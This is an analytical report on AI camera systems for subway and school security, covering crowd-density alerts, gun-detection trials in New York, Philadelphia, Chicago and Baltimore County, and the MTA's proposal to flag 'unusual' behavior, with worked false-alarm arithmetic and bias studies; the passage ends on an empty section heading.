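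A hypothetical platform has 500 square meters of usable floor. A train has just taken everyone away, and 100 people arrive each minute. Half stay in the 100 square meters nearest the stairs, and the rest spread out. The next train is due after four minutes but doesn't come.

| Minutes since the last train | People on the platform | Average density | Density near the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 0.8 | 2 |
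| 6 | 600 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 8 | 800 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 2.4 | 6 |

The area near the stairs reaches four people per square meter after eight minutes, while the platform average is still 1.6, which looks harmless. Real passengers would probably slow the crowding by moving along the platform as the stairs filled up, unless columns or other people blocked the way.

An alert at three people per square meter would come at six minutes, two minutes before the density reached four. A forecast could give four minutes' warning. At four minutes, 200 people are near the stairs and 50 more are arriving each minute, so the software can calculate that the number will reach 400 at eight minutes. But this only works if the software has information about the delay. Data from fare gates and train locations could supply much of the forecast without cameras. The cameras would mainly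 help by showing where on the platform people are standing.

An undercount could delay the alert until there is no warning time left. If the software misses a quarter of the people, it reports three per square meter when there are four, and the alert comes two minutes late.

### What staff can do in a few minutes

If staff in the example close the entrance as soon as they get the alert at six minutes, and people already past the gates take another minute to reach the platform, the density near the stairs stops rising at 3.5. If closing the entrance takes three minutes, the density reaches five. That delay could matter more than any improvement in the software.

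Closing an entrance also moves the crowd elsewhere. The stairs or the sidewalk may then become dangerously packed, so the operator needs to watch those places too.

Skipping stops can help or hurt, depending on which way people are going. At Itaewon on Halloween, many passengers are arriving to join a crowd in the street, so a train that doesn't stop keeps more people from joining it. On the imaginary platform, people are waiting to leave. A train that skipped the station would leave them all there, when they need a train with room on it. Skipping would make sense for trains that would unload many passengers onto the platform and pick up few. The control room can't tell from a density alert alone which situation it has.

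Staff can also direct people away from the stairs, stop a down escalator or make announcements. These steps are less drastic, so an operator can afford to take them early and sometimes unnecessarily. It should probably act at lower densities than a city does in a public square, because a push that would be harmless in a square can send someone onto the tracks. (The MTA took up platform-edge crowding separately in its 2026 track project.)

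### Sudden rushes

Counting people works for crowds that build up over minutes or hours. The MTA also asked about sudden surges and stampedes, which can start with smoke, a loud bang or a false rumor of a gunman. Suppose 160 people run toward one stairway and crowd into the 20 square meters at its foot. The density there rises from almost zero to eight people per square meter in perhaps ten seconds. The number of people on the platform hasn't changed, so a forecast based on arrivals and departures would show nothing unusual beforehand.

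Density is also a less reliable warning when people are running. *Microscopic dynamics at the Running of the Bulls* (2022) examined falls at another San Fermín event, in which people run through the streets ahead of bulls. The first fall came after an increase in local density, but the researchers couldn't find a clear density threshold for falls.

Software could instead detect people running. The French trials tested this, but produced too few alerts to judge how well it worked. An alert would come too late to prevent the rush, but it could still help a control room stop trains from entering the station, open the emergency gates and send medical help.

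## 2024 to 2026: searching for guns with scanners and cameras

In March 2024 Eric Adams, then New York's mayor, announced that police would test an AI weapons scanner in the subway. The scanner, Evolv Express, is a pair of columns that people walk between. The 30-day trial started in late July at Fulton Center in lower Manhattan and faced skeptical riders and a threatened lawsuit, according to ABC News' *New York City turns to AI-powered scanners*. Critics of the MTA's camera plan later cited the trial's results, although cameras work very differently from the scanner.

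### The scanner test in New York

The NYPD published its results that October in a statement of four sentences. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gives the figures:

| Measure | NYPD figure |
|---|---|
| Stations | 20 |
| Length of trial | 30 days |
| Scans | 2,749 |
| Knives found | 12 |
| Guns found | 0 |
| False alarms | 118 (4.29% of scans) |

Press accounts mostly agree with this, but some report more scans. ABC News wrote of "nearly 3,000 searches." *New York City's MTA Explores How to Use AI* (Martinez, 2026), a reprint of THE CITY's article about the MTA's request, gives more than 3,000, along with the same 12 knives, no guns and over 100 false alarms. Somebody probably rounded the police figure incorrectly, since even counting a second search for each of the 130 alerts would bring the total to only 2,879. The difference hardly matters, because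 118 false alarms in 3,000 scans would still be about 4%.

If all 12 knives were correct alerts, the scanner was right in 12 of 130 alerts, or about 9%. The share could be lower, because police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that riders may carry. amNewYork pointed out that it's also unclear whether the false alarms were for suspected guns or knives.

The absence of guns is harder to interpret. Sommerfeldt reports in *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways* that riders could decline a scan and enter through another turnstile, so the people scanned were not a representative sample. The sample was also small, with about 91 scans a day in a system with more than three million daily riders. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun and nobody avoided the scanner, a perfect scanner would still have a 76% chance of finding no guns in 2,749 scans.

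The figures also don't include recall, the share of guns passing through the scanners that were detected. Police had no way of knowing whether riders the scanner cleared were carrying guns, though the hedge fund Stoic Point Capital, an early investor in Evolv, called the trial a success in which no guns got through. Donald Maye of IPVM, which tests security equipment, suspected that police had set the scanners to a low sensitivity, which risks missing some weapons. He told Sommerfeldt that a 4% false alarm rate seemed low given how many metal objects New Yorkers carry.

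Even a false alarm rate of about 4% would be unworkable for the whole subway, because scanning three million riders a day would produce about 129,000 false alarms. Evolv's chief executive, Peter George, told investors in March 2024 that he did not consider subways a good use for the product. The city paid nothing for the trial, according to City & State New York (2024), and had not signed a contract with Evolv when the results came out.

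### The federal case against Evolv

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of making false claims about how well its scanner detects weapons and ignores harmless personal items, including in schools. The FTC announced a settlement at the same time, with a proposed order that would bar Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons with AI and require it to let certain schools cancel their contracts, which generally ran for several years.

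The commission's complaint covered Evolv's marketing across the country rather than the subway trial. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the first count alleged that Evolv made claims that were both false and unsubstantiated. A claim is unsubstantiated if the company lacks adequate evidence for it, even if the claim is true. A settlement also isn't a court finding that the allegations are correct. Still, the case is a good reason for the MTA to ask for test results before it considers any vendor's accuracy claims.

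### What a scanner and a camera can detect

Evolv's columns produce low-frequency electromagnetic fields. Metal passing between the columns disturbs the fields, and software checks whether the disturbance resembles one caused by a weapon. If it does, a screen shows a colored box over the part of the person's body where the object was detected, and a guard searches there. The scanner can find a gun under a coat, but only on people who walk through a staffed checkpoint.

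A camera can cover a whole platform without stopping anyone, but the software can find a gun only when it is visible. The software can therefore help people respond once somebody has drawn a gun, but it can't replace a search at the entrance.

The Evolv results provide almost no evidence about how many false alarms cameras would produce. The scanner checked each person once as they walked through, and keys or a laptop could trigger a false alarm. Camera software checks the same person thousands of times as they wait for a train, and anything with roughly the outline of a gun can trigger a false alarm.

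### How software finds a gun in a picture

The first difficulty is that a gun can occupy very few pixels. Suppose a camera with a 90-degree field of view produces images 1,920 pixels wide. Ten meters away, the image spans 20 meters, so each meter gets 96 pixels and a 20-centimeter handgun gets about 19. Many detectors shrink images to save computing time. Shrinking this one to 640 pixels wide would leave the gun about six pixels long, little more than a dark smudge. The software can instead analyze the full-size image in overlapping tiles, but this takes several times as much computing.

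At that size many things look like guns. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) describes adding the person's posture as evidence, because people hold a gun in a distinctive way. In one example, software that used only the object's appearance identified a student's book as a gun, and adding the position of the student's body removed the error. In another, posture helped the software find a gun it had otherwise missed, which can happen when a hand or another person covers part of the weapon. Posture can also mislead, since people hold phones and drills in much the same way.

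Requiring a detection in several consecutive frames prevents fewer false alarms than one might expect, because errors in neighboring frames are related. An umbrella that looks like a gun in one frame will probably look like one a tenth of a second later. If the errors were unrelated, software that wrongly detects a gun in 1% of frames would make three errors in a row only once in a million tries. The requirement also makes the software miss more real guns. Software that detects a real gun in 80% of frames will detect it in all three frames of a given sequence only about half the time, and a gun may be in view for just a second or two.

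*Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) reverses the usual order. Its first stage classifies a whole piece of video as containing a gun or not. If the video is classified as containing one, an object detector then looks for the gun's exact position in the frames. The detector skips most of the video, which saves computing, and it gives a reviewer a marked object to check. But it can't find guns in video that the first stage discards. If each stage succeeds with 90% of the guns it receives, together they find 81%. The paper also compares existing methods for recognizing actions in video and concludes that they may not identify guns accurately in poor-quality footage or unpredictable conditions.

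Improvements like these are real, but software that scores well on a collection of clips can still raise far too many false alarms. A single camera records 8,640 ten-second clips a day. If software wrongly flags 1% of clips without a gun, it would raise about 86 false alarms per camera daily. To keep false alarms to one per camera per week, it could wrongly flag only about one in 60,000 clips. A test with a few thousand clips can't distinguish software that good from software ten times worse.

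### Philadelphia and Chicago

ZeroEyes, a company based near Philadelphia, sells software of this kind to transit agencies, schools and businesses. Its employees check each detection before the customer receives an alert. SEPTA, Philadelphia's transit agency, was the first transit system to deploy the software, and planned in January 2023 to use it with about 300 cameras on two subway lines, according to Vision Systems Design's *PA Transit Authority to Deploy AI Gun Detection System* (2023).

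SEPTA ended the contract that December because the software was incompatible with its analog cameras, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, told 6abc that the agency's security equipment was "archaic" and that the company had not realized this at first. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well the software detects guns, and a short survey of the cameras beforehand could have prevented the problem. Old cameras aren't always an obstacle, since TfL ran its software on 20-year-old analog ones. But TfL mostly looked for people, who cover far more of the picture than a handgun, and it published no detection rate from its staged weapon tests.

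The Chicago Transit Authority (CTA) went much further in August 2024, when it announced a trial of ZeroEyes to detect only "brandished firearms" (CTA, 2024). The 12-month contract cost $200,000 (Progressive Railroading, 2024). The trial covered roughly 250 of the agency's more than 33,000 cameras, and the CTA chose the 250 partly by ridership and crime data (The Trace, 2024). Confirmed alerts went to the CTA, the city's emergency management office and the police.

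Within days, someone killed four people on a Blue Line train, and ZeroEyes sent no alert because its software was analyzing only platform cameras. The case shows how little a small trial can cover, and it makes the MTA's mention of cameras in subway cars easier to understand.

By April 2025 ZeroEyes had made 82 detections, 10 of them of actual firearms, and police had arrested six people and confiscated six guns. Kevin Ryan, the CTA's vice president of security, gave the agency's board these figures, according to Security Today's *CTA expanding gun-detecting camera surveillance program*. One of those arrested had robbed two passengers.

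Ten out of 82 is a precision of about 12%, but it is unclear how much human review had already taken place. Ryan told the board that when reviewers think a gun is a toy or belongs to a police officer, they send the CTA an "FYI email" instead of an urgent notification, according to Streetsblog Chicago's *CTA board approves expansion of contract for gun-detecting security cams* (2025). If the 82 detections include these emails, police received fewer than 72 false alarms. If the 82 exclude detections that reviewers dismissed as umbrellas or phones, the software's own precision was below 12%, perhaps far below.

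Ryan said that reviewers would report anything that looks like a real gun, including a realistic toy, as a probable firearm, and that many people commit robberies with replicas. Unlike an alert about an umbrella, an alert about a replica can be useful during a robbery, but it can be dangerous when the person holding the replica is a child. Board member Michael Eaddy worried that police might respond aggressively to someone with a nonlethal object. Ryan answered that he could not rule this out, but that officers must assess the scene for themselves.

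The board approved a $1.2 million contract to expand the software to about 1,500 cameras, still on platforms, through the summer of 2026. Ed Yohnka of the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, objected that the technology had not shown results and that the CTA had held no public discussion. Supporters say the software offers a chance to check a possible gun early. At Navy Pier, a Chicago tourist attraction, ZeroEyes had sent 45 alerts by September 2024. None was a security problem, but staff could look into each, according to CBS News' *Head of security at Navy Pier*.

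The expansion seems to have been slow. Ten months after the vote, the CTA was still preparing to extend the system "real soon," according to CBS News' *CTA planning to expand AI gun detection technology* (2026). By November 2026 it was using ZeroEyes at all of its train stations and credited it with 30 arrests, according to Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026). Of those, 24 came after April 2025, a little over one a month, compared with a little under one a month in the original trial. If the CTA put the first 250 cameras where guns were most likely, the later ones should add fewer arrests, though the low number may only reflect how recently it added most of them. Thirty arrests is a meaningful result for a city, but the software's precision can't be calculated without the number of alerts, and nobody has published how many visible guns it missed.

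### The bag of chips in Baltimore County

Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use a similar product called Omnilert. The company offers human reviewers to check alerts, but customers can use their own staff instead, according to Education Week (2025). Baltimore County chose to use its own staff.

On the evening of October 20, 2025, a student named Taki Allen was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice, eating Doritos. He finished them and put the bag in his pocket, according to The Baltimore Banner. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

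- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sent an alert about a possible gun.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety managers and a police department liaison reviewed the image and canceled the alert.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first police officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

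Officers pointed their guns at Allen, told him to get on the ground, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the chip bag. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that the police defended their response.

The reviewers had done their job within two minutes. The failure was that Omnilert had sent the unconfirmed alert to other people at the same time. Fifteen people received it, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to a report by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education that The Baltimore Banner described that November. The school system says these notifications were only for awareness. But the principal opened the link in the text message, watched the video and paused it to zoom in on Allen's hand, and so missed the cancellation. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and didn't see until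 after police had cleared the grounds that the alert had been canceled eleven minutes before the call to the school's officer.

By the time officers arrived, the report stated as fact that a person had a weapon, even though three people had rejected the image the software flagged. If Omnilert had sent the alert only to the reviewers until one of them confirmed it, the principal would have had nothing to report. ZeroEyes works roughly this way in Chicago. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and training twice a year. Investigators could not verify that staff had received the original training in person because nobody produced attendance records.

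A company spokesperson said the software erred because the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general instead attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was near his hip and held something that stuck out slightly past his fingers. Saying that the software mistook a chip bag for a gun is fair but probably incomplete, since both factors could have contributed.

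The inspector general also found no racial bias in the alert, reasoning that the software analyzes a moving object and not a person's race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part. The report's reasoning doesn't rule out bias, because software that never receives a person's race can still make more errors for people with darker skin, for example if it is worse at distinguishing a dark object from a dark hand. Testing for this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups. That comparison would not cover the principal's decision to call an officer, which the grandfather also questioned.

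The county had other false alarms. After another Omnilert alert, police searched Parkville High School and staff moved students to a supervised area, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267*. Officers found no weapon. In December 2025, a detector at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, wrongly identified a student's clarinet as a gun, causing a lockdown, according to OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025).

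Such cases don't reveal the error rate, so the inspector general's totals are more useful. Omnilert had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required calling the police, which puts the software's precision for dangerous situations below 1%. Reviewers dismissed nearly all the other alerts without anyone outside the school system hearing of them.

### False alarms across 15,000 cameras

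If each of the MTA's 15,000 station cameras produced one false alarm a week, together they would produce about 2,100 a day. To keep the total to 50 a day, each camera could produce only one every 300 days, or one in 259 million frames at ten frames per second.

The American deployments suggest that this is achievable. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in Baltimore County's system. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 10,000 alerts over roughly two years, the same rate on 15,000 cameras would be about 4 to 22 a day. A subway's rate would probably be higher, because schools are nearly empty at night and on weekends, and the county didn't have the software in every school until spring 2024. Chicago's system had 82 detections on 250 cameras in about 32 weeks, which would be 22 a day on 15,000 cameras, but that count came after at least some human review. These rates are much lower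 than one false alarm per camera per week. But a company can lower them by raising the detection threshold, and neither system has a published recall.

Human review can make an imprecise system tolerable, within limits. In the next table, one gun a day is visible to the 15,000 cameras, and the software detects 90% of such guns. Reviewers spend 30 seconds on each alert. They dismiss 99% of false alarms and, by mistake, 10% of real guns. All of these numbers are invented except the number of cameras.

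| False alarms per camera | False alarms per day | Review time per day | False alarms reaching police per day | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 15,000 | 125 hours | 150 | 0.5% |
| One a week | 2,143 | 18 hours | 21 | 4% |
| One in 300 days | 50 | 25 minutes | 0.5 | 62% |

In every row, review lowers the share of guns reported to the police from 90% to 81%. In the middle row, reviewers who are right about harmless objects 99% of the time would still send armed officers after 21 people a day who have no gun. Only in the last row would police have good reason to believe an alert. Review works best when the software already raises few false alarms, and it can't make up for software that is wrong very often.

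The cost also depends less on the number of alerts than the table suggests. Even if the work takes only 25 minutes a day, somebody has to be ready at every hour, because an alert about a drawn gun can't wait. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time employees, allowing for vacations and sick leave. Adding a second post, so that two alerts can be reviewed at once, would bring the total to about ten employees, or $1 million a year at $100,000 each for pay and benefits. The MTA could spread this cost over other kinds of alerts if the same people reviewed those too, but they would have more to distract them from a gun.

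Buying review from a vendor raises the contract price. The CTA's first contract works out to $800 per camera for a year, including ZeroEyes's reviewers. Baltimore County supplies its own reviewers and pays $2.6 million over three years, or about $90 per camera per year. The reviewers' labor explains some of that gap, but probably not all of it, since the contracts differ in size and the products may differ too. At the CTA's price, 15,000 cameras would cost $12 million a year, although a buyer that large could expect a discount.

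The MTA could check a vendor's false alarm rate fairly cheaply. If 90 ordinary station cameras ran for ten days without a false alarm, the MTA could be 95% confident that the true rate at similar cameras was below one per camera every 300 days. If there were a few false alarms, it would have to run the test longer to reach the same conclusion. To measure recall, the share of guns the system detects, police could carry visible training weapons past the same cameras. Both tests have to use the same alert threshold, because a vendor could otherwise pass the first by setting it high and the second by setting it low.

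## April 2025 to January 2026: the dispute over detecting "unusual" behavior

On April 28, 2025, the MTA's security chief, Michael Kemper, told the board's safety committee that the agency was "studying and piloting technology like AI" to sense trouble on subway platforms, according to 1010 WINS's *MTA hopes to use AI to spot 'potential trouble' in subway system*. If someone was "acting out, irrational," the software could trigger an alert, and security staff or police could respond before anything happened. Kemper called this "predictive prevention," according to Gothamist's *MTA wants AI to flag 'problematic behavior' in NYC subways* (2025). Seven months later, the MTA asked firms about detecting unusual behavior.

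The MTA was under pressure over crime at the time. Police had recorded 10 murders and 573 felony assaults in the transit system in 2024, the most assaults since at least 1997. The federal transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had threatened to withhold funding unless the agency presented a plan to reduce crime.

### What the MTA was testing

Accounts of the meeting differ on how far the work had gone. Fox-Sowell wrote in *AI cameras will flag 'problematic behavior' in New York subways, MTA says* that the agency "will deploy" the cameras. The next day, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2025), a New York privacy and civil rights group, said Kemper had admitted to testing AI that scored how rationally riders behaved and to giving surveillance data to private researchers.

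The MTA's own records describe more modest plans. According to the minutes, Kemper spoke about the potential to sense incidents "in the future." His slides in the MTA's *Safety Committee Meeting* (2025) mention no pilot, only a plan to use technology to get more out of the cameras. In July, Crichlow (2025) told federal regulators that the presentation had covered initiatives to "explore" AI. Kemper interrupted his description of the alerts to say "this is what we're exploring."

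It is unclear what Kemper meant by "piloting." The MTA was testing technology at the time, but Crichlow's letter describes it as technology for detecting people who enter the tracks. Earlier tests of that kind had combined cameras with lasers and video analytics, according to Route Fifty's *New York MTA seeks AI subway 'track intrusion' tech* (2026). Kemper may have meant these tests or vendor demonstrations, since he also said the agency was working with technology companies to see what was on the market. A real trial of behavior software seems unlikely, because in December the MTA was still asking firms what such software could do, and in April 2026 it still listed assessing "possible predictive tools" as a next step.

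S.T.O.P.'s claim about data is harder to check. Fox-Sowell quotes Kemper as saying the MTA can share "internally and externally, and with our enforcement partners," presumably meaning video. The quote doesn't show whether vendors or researchers had received any.

### Looking for a named action

The more straightforward way to detect behavior is to give the software a list of actions, such as a fight or a fall.

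An action detector takes a short clip, perhaps 32 frames, and scores each action on its list. A single frame is often not enough because a hug and a shove can look the same for an instant. Some systems first reduce each person to a stick figure of joints and then apply a rule. The rule for a fall might be that someone's hips drop close to the floor within a second and stay there for ten seconds. Someone who crouches to tie a shoe would not meet that rule, but someone who drops onto the floor to sit against a wall might.

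The software barely has to interpret behavior to detect someone lingering at the platform edge. An engineer draws a line on the image, and the software sends an alert if someone's feet stay beyond it for too long. London's trial set the limit at 30 seconds.

When the software flags a named action, such as fighting, a reviewer can check whether it happened, although people will disagree about some cases, such as children play-fighting. But the software can only find actions that are on its list.

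### Looking for anything unusual

Anomaly detection needs no list. Engineers train the software on many hours of ordinary video, often by having it predict each frame from the ones just before it. It becomes good at predicting what it has encountered often, so a large prediction error suggests that something uncommon is happening. A simplified version of the score is:

surprise = −log₂(share of people who move this way)

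Each time the share halves, the score rises by one. The shares below are invented, and the software sends an alert at a score of 10:

| What the person is doing | Share who move this way | Surprise | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the exit | 1 in 4 | 2 | No |
| Standing close behind a passenger and stealing a wallet | 1 in 8 | 3 | No |
| Standing in a dangerously dense crowd at 8:40 a.m. | 1 in 16 | 4 | No |
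| Sweeping a white cane along the floor | 1 in 4,096 | 12 | Yes |
| Lying on the floor during a seizure | 1 in 65,536 | 16 | Yes |

Software that flags unusual behavior would detect a seizure, which could save a life and might not have been on a list of behaviors to look for. It would also flag a blind passenger who is doing nothing wrong. It would miss a thief, who from a camera's distance moves like everyone else in the crowd. It could also miss overcrowding, the MTA's own main example. If a platform is overcrowded every weekday morning, software trained on that platform will learn that overcrowding is normal.

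What counts as rare also depends on which video the engineers use for training. Running is common when a train is about to leave but rare at three in the morning. A detector trained on video from February may flag many passengers on the day of a parade.

A milder use of this kind of score would be to choose which ten of several thousand feeds appear on an operator's screens. Showing the ten with the highest scores may be better than rotating through the feeds in order. Operators would still look at blind passengers more often than at others, but nobody would send an officer because of the score alone.

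### Detecting a shove and predicting one

Several of the attacks that alarmed New Yorkers were shoves onto the tracks. An imaginary case shows what a camera could record at each stage:

| Time | What the camera shows | Who else looks like this |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes before | A man paces along the platform | Many people waiting for a late train |
| Five seconds before | He walks up behind a passenger near the edge | Nearly everyone about to board |
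| The shove | His arms extend and the passenger falls | Almost nobody |

Detecting the shove is an ordinary recognition problem. An alert would come too late to stop the attack, but it could still stop the train. Predicting the shove is a different problem because video from ten minutes earlier may show nothing that distinguishes the attacker from other people who pace. If so, more training or a better camera wouldn't help.

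The numbers are also much worse for prediction. Riders take close to 4 million subway trips a day, and 573 felony assaults a year is fewer than two a day. If there were two attackers a day, software that identified 90% of them in advance and wrongly flagged only one harmless rider in 10,000 would still flag about 400 harmless riders a day and 1.8 attackers, or about 220 harmless riders per attacker. Nobody has demonstrated software that accurate.

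A few warning signs fall in between. Someone standing beyond the yellow line is in danger whatever they intend, so an alert is useful even without a prediction of what they will do next. The train-mounted camera that Khalifeh described in November 2026 would also track "erratic movement" at the platform edge. How useful that is depends on whether "erratic" means stumbling toward the edge or just moving oddly near it.

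### Models that describe video in words

Vision-language models have made it much easier to add an action to the list. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models with no special training for the task. Each model wrote a short description of a clip. A separate language model then scored how strongly the description implied each label, such as "fighting" or "normal," and the label with the highest score was assigned to the clip. An operator only has to type another label to look for something new.

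The results for fights are below. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the false positive rate is the share of normal clips that the software labeled as fights.

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 86.25% | 20.5% | 93% |
| VideoLLaMA-3 | 83.25% | 8.5% | 75% |
| NVILA | 82.5% | 14% | 79% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 82.25% | 24.5% | 89% |

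The accuracies are within four points of each other, but the models make different errors. VideoLLaMA-3 raises the fewest false alarms but misses a quarter of the fights. Even its false alarm rate of 8.5% would be unworkable on a platform. At that rate, software that checked ten-second clips would raise over 700 false alarms per camera per day. The real number would probably be lower, because most platform video shows people standing around, but it would have to be thousands of times lower to be practical.

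Benschop and colleagues also blurred people's faces, as an agency might do to protect privacy. Accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points and false positives rose by 2 to 10.5. They considered the models promising for simple tasks like finding fights but not reliable enough for complex surveillance without supervision.

Those were small models, and larger ones have come out since. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested four newer systems on 118 minutes of published British police body camera video, from 27 recordings. The systems had to report events of 16 types, such as handcuffing or use of a Taser, and give the time of each. The best one had an F1 score of 63.1%. F1 combines precision (the share of reported events that were correct) and recall (the share of real events that were reported). A reported event counted as correct only if it had the right label and overlapped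 the real one closely enough in time, so some of the errors were in timing.

More worrying, 13.6% of the events the best system reported were not supported by anything in the recording. A reviewer can catch such an error only by watching the clip instead of relying on the written summary. The results could be better on a subway platform, where the cameras don't shake as body cameras do, or worse, because platform cameras are farther from the people. The recordings overrepresent severe, newsworthy incidents, and Mustafa and Husain present them as a pilot set.

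Speed is another limit. All four systems processed a minute of video in under 39 seconds. At 39 seconds, the MTA would need 9,750 copies of a system running at once to keep up with 15,000 cameras.

### Error rates across groups of people

Researchers have found bias in software of this kind, though not consistently and not always in the direction one would expect.

*Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) is the most direct test of whether skin color affects action detection software. It changed the skin color of people in videos and compared the labels from three action detectors before and after. Some of the labels changed even though the actions were the same, which shows that skin color can affect the software. The result doesn't show who would be harmed, because a changed label isn't necessarily a more threatening one.

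*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that four models recognized actions about equally well across demographic groups, with standard deviations below 2.3%. But the models answered "standing" for 66% to 88% of the videos, and a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer will have small gaps between groups. Such a model may also be of little use for detecting fights.

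The effect of a suspect's race on AI judgments seems to depend heavily on how ambiguous the situation is. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested 11 language models on pairs of emergency call transcripts that differed only in whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man. The description made almost no difference when the call was about a stabbing or a street fight in progress. When the caller reported a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar, the models rated the English version slightly more urgent if he was described as Black. In another scenario, the description tended to make them rate the call less urgent. The study used text rather than video, but the pattern is relevant to the MTA because "unusual" behavior is ambiguous almost by definition.

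Older image models gave similarly mixed results. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a test in which models were shown matching pictures of a person in a ski mask who could be a skier or a mugger. One model attributed suspicious intent to people of every group tested, but invented a gun in a picture of a Black person. Another used the words "criminal" and "suspicious" only for the white man. A vendor's general statement that its product is unbiased would therefore be weak evidence. The MTA would need false alarm rates from its own cameras, broken down by group and type of alert.

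### The MTA's case for exploring the technology

In January 2026, when the request for information became news, the MTA's case had three main parts.

People can't watch every camera feed, and nobody in the dispute denied it. But that is a reason to use any software that helps staff choose where to look. It supports detecting people on the tracks, which is easier and less contentious, just as much as detecting "unusual" behavior, and it doesn't show that software can recognize trouble before it starts.

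One argument for the plan is that AI only assists human decisions. Kemper called it a "tool" in his interview with Martine. Human review helps most when the reviewer can tell whether the alert is right. A reviewer can check an alert about a gun by looking for the gun, but one who confirms that a person is behaving unusually, which is probably true, may still not know whether to do anything. Reviewers may also trust the software too much. Mustafa and Husain cite research on this and therefore treat the effectiveness of human review as something to test. In April, Kemper said an alert "would trigger a response," which left little room for a reviewer, although he was speaking off the cuff about something that didn't exist yet.

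Kemper said that refusing to explore AI would be "malpractice." This is a reasonable argument for asking questions, since the request cost little and committed the MTA to nothing. It doesn't justify deployment, because a serious exploration must be able to end in a decision not to deploy. The MTA made that outcome less likely by not asking vendors for error rates. Kemper also called the potential value to riders "immense," but he gave no figures, and in France very few interventions had depended on the software.

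### Who defines "unusual"?

Jerome Greco, digital forensics supervisor at the Legal Aid Society, which provides free legal services in New York, asked who would decide what counts as unusual or unsafe. "Are we essentially now policing people for being strange?" he said to Martine. A system that used anomaly detection would be doing that, while one that looked for a list of named actions mostly would not. The MTA had not chosen between the two.

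The MTA's request had already assigned this job to experts in behavioral science and psychology. They could help. For example, they might point out that people with some disabilities rock back and forth, or that a person who has decided to jump may stand very still. But experts may disagree with each other, and the MTA could measure how often they do before buying anything.

Two experts could independently watch the same 1,000 clips and mark the ones with unusual behavior. Say each marks 50, and they give the same answer for 940 clips. That is 94% agreement, which sounds excellent. But most of it comes from the clips where nothing happens. They disagree on 60 clips, so only 20 of the 50 that each expert marked are the same. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

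kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 5% of the clips at random would agree on 90.5% of them, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Software trained on these labels would have no clear target, and a vendor could make the software's accuracy look better or worse by choosing which expert's labels to compare it with.

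Experts can also be biased. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) notes that SPOT, a program in which officers at US airports watched passengers for suspicious behavior, drew criticism for racial bias. The MTA could make better use of its experts by having them replace the word "unusual" with a list of observable events, as France did in its decree. "A person is lying on the floor and has not moved for 30 seconds" is a definition that two people can apply in the same way.

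### What happens after an alert?

Greco also asked what happens after an alert, and warned of "very negative" interactions with police. The response to an alert matters as much as the error rate. With 220 false alerts for each correct one, a loudspeaker announcement might still be worthwhile, because a mistaken announcement harms almost nobody. Sending armed officers would be worthwhile only if stopping one attack justified 220 mistaken stops, some of which could go badly.

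Sending police can also cause violence. At the same April meeting, Kemper told the committee that 30% of assaults in the subway were on police officers, and that most of these happened while officers were enforcing rules about fares and conduct. He was describing the danger officers face, but the figures also suggest that sending them to more people who are merely "acting out" would lead to more confrontations. Some of those people will be mentally ill or frightened, and a stranger giving orders may make things worse.

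Sending MTA staff instead of police wouldn't necessarily solve this. Nessen (2026) reports in *MTA will test body-worn cameras on bus fare enforcement teams* that in October 2026, MTA fare inspectors wrestled a Brooklyn school dean, Kyle Taylor, to the ground over a $3 bus fare that he said he had paid. Taylor appeared a week later with his arm in a sling. The inspectors acted too forcefully on suspicion of a small offense. AI wasn't involved, but the same thing could as easily happen after an AI alert.

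Toronto's transit agency chose a gentler response to antisocial behavior. It planned to monitor stations in real time and address people over the loudspeakers, according to *TTC rolling out tool that will let it call out bad behaviour* (Freeman, 2026). A loudspeaker warning wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but it would suit the much more common cases of someone smoking or standing too close to the platform edge. The MTA could similarly match its response to the type of alert, sending medical help for a fall and police for a fight.

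Justin Harrison of the New York Civil Liberties Union, another critic of the April plan, argued that safety comes from investing in communities, not surveillance. The MTA is not a social services agency, but it has other alternatives to surveillance. By November 2026 it had put metal barriers along parts of the platforms at more than 150 stations, according to Khalifeh. These barriers can stop some falls and shoves without anyone predicting them.

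### The charge of pseudoscience

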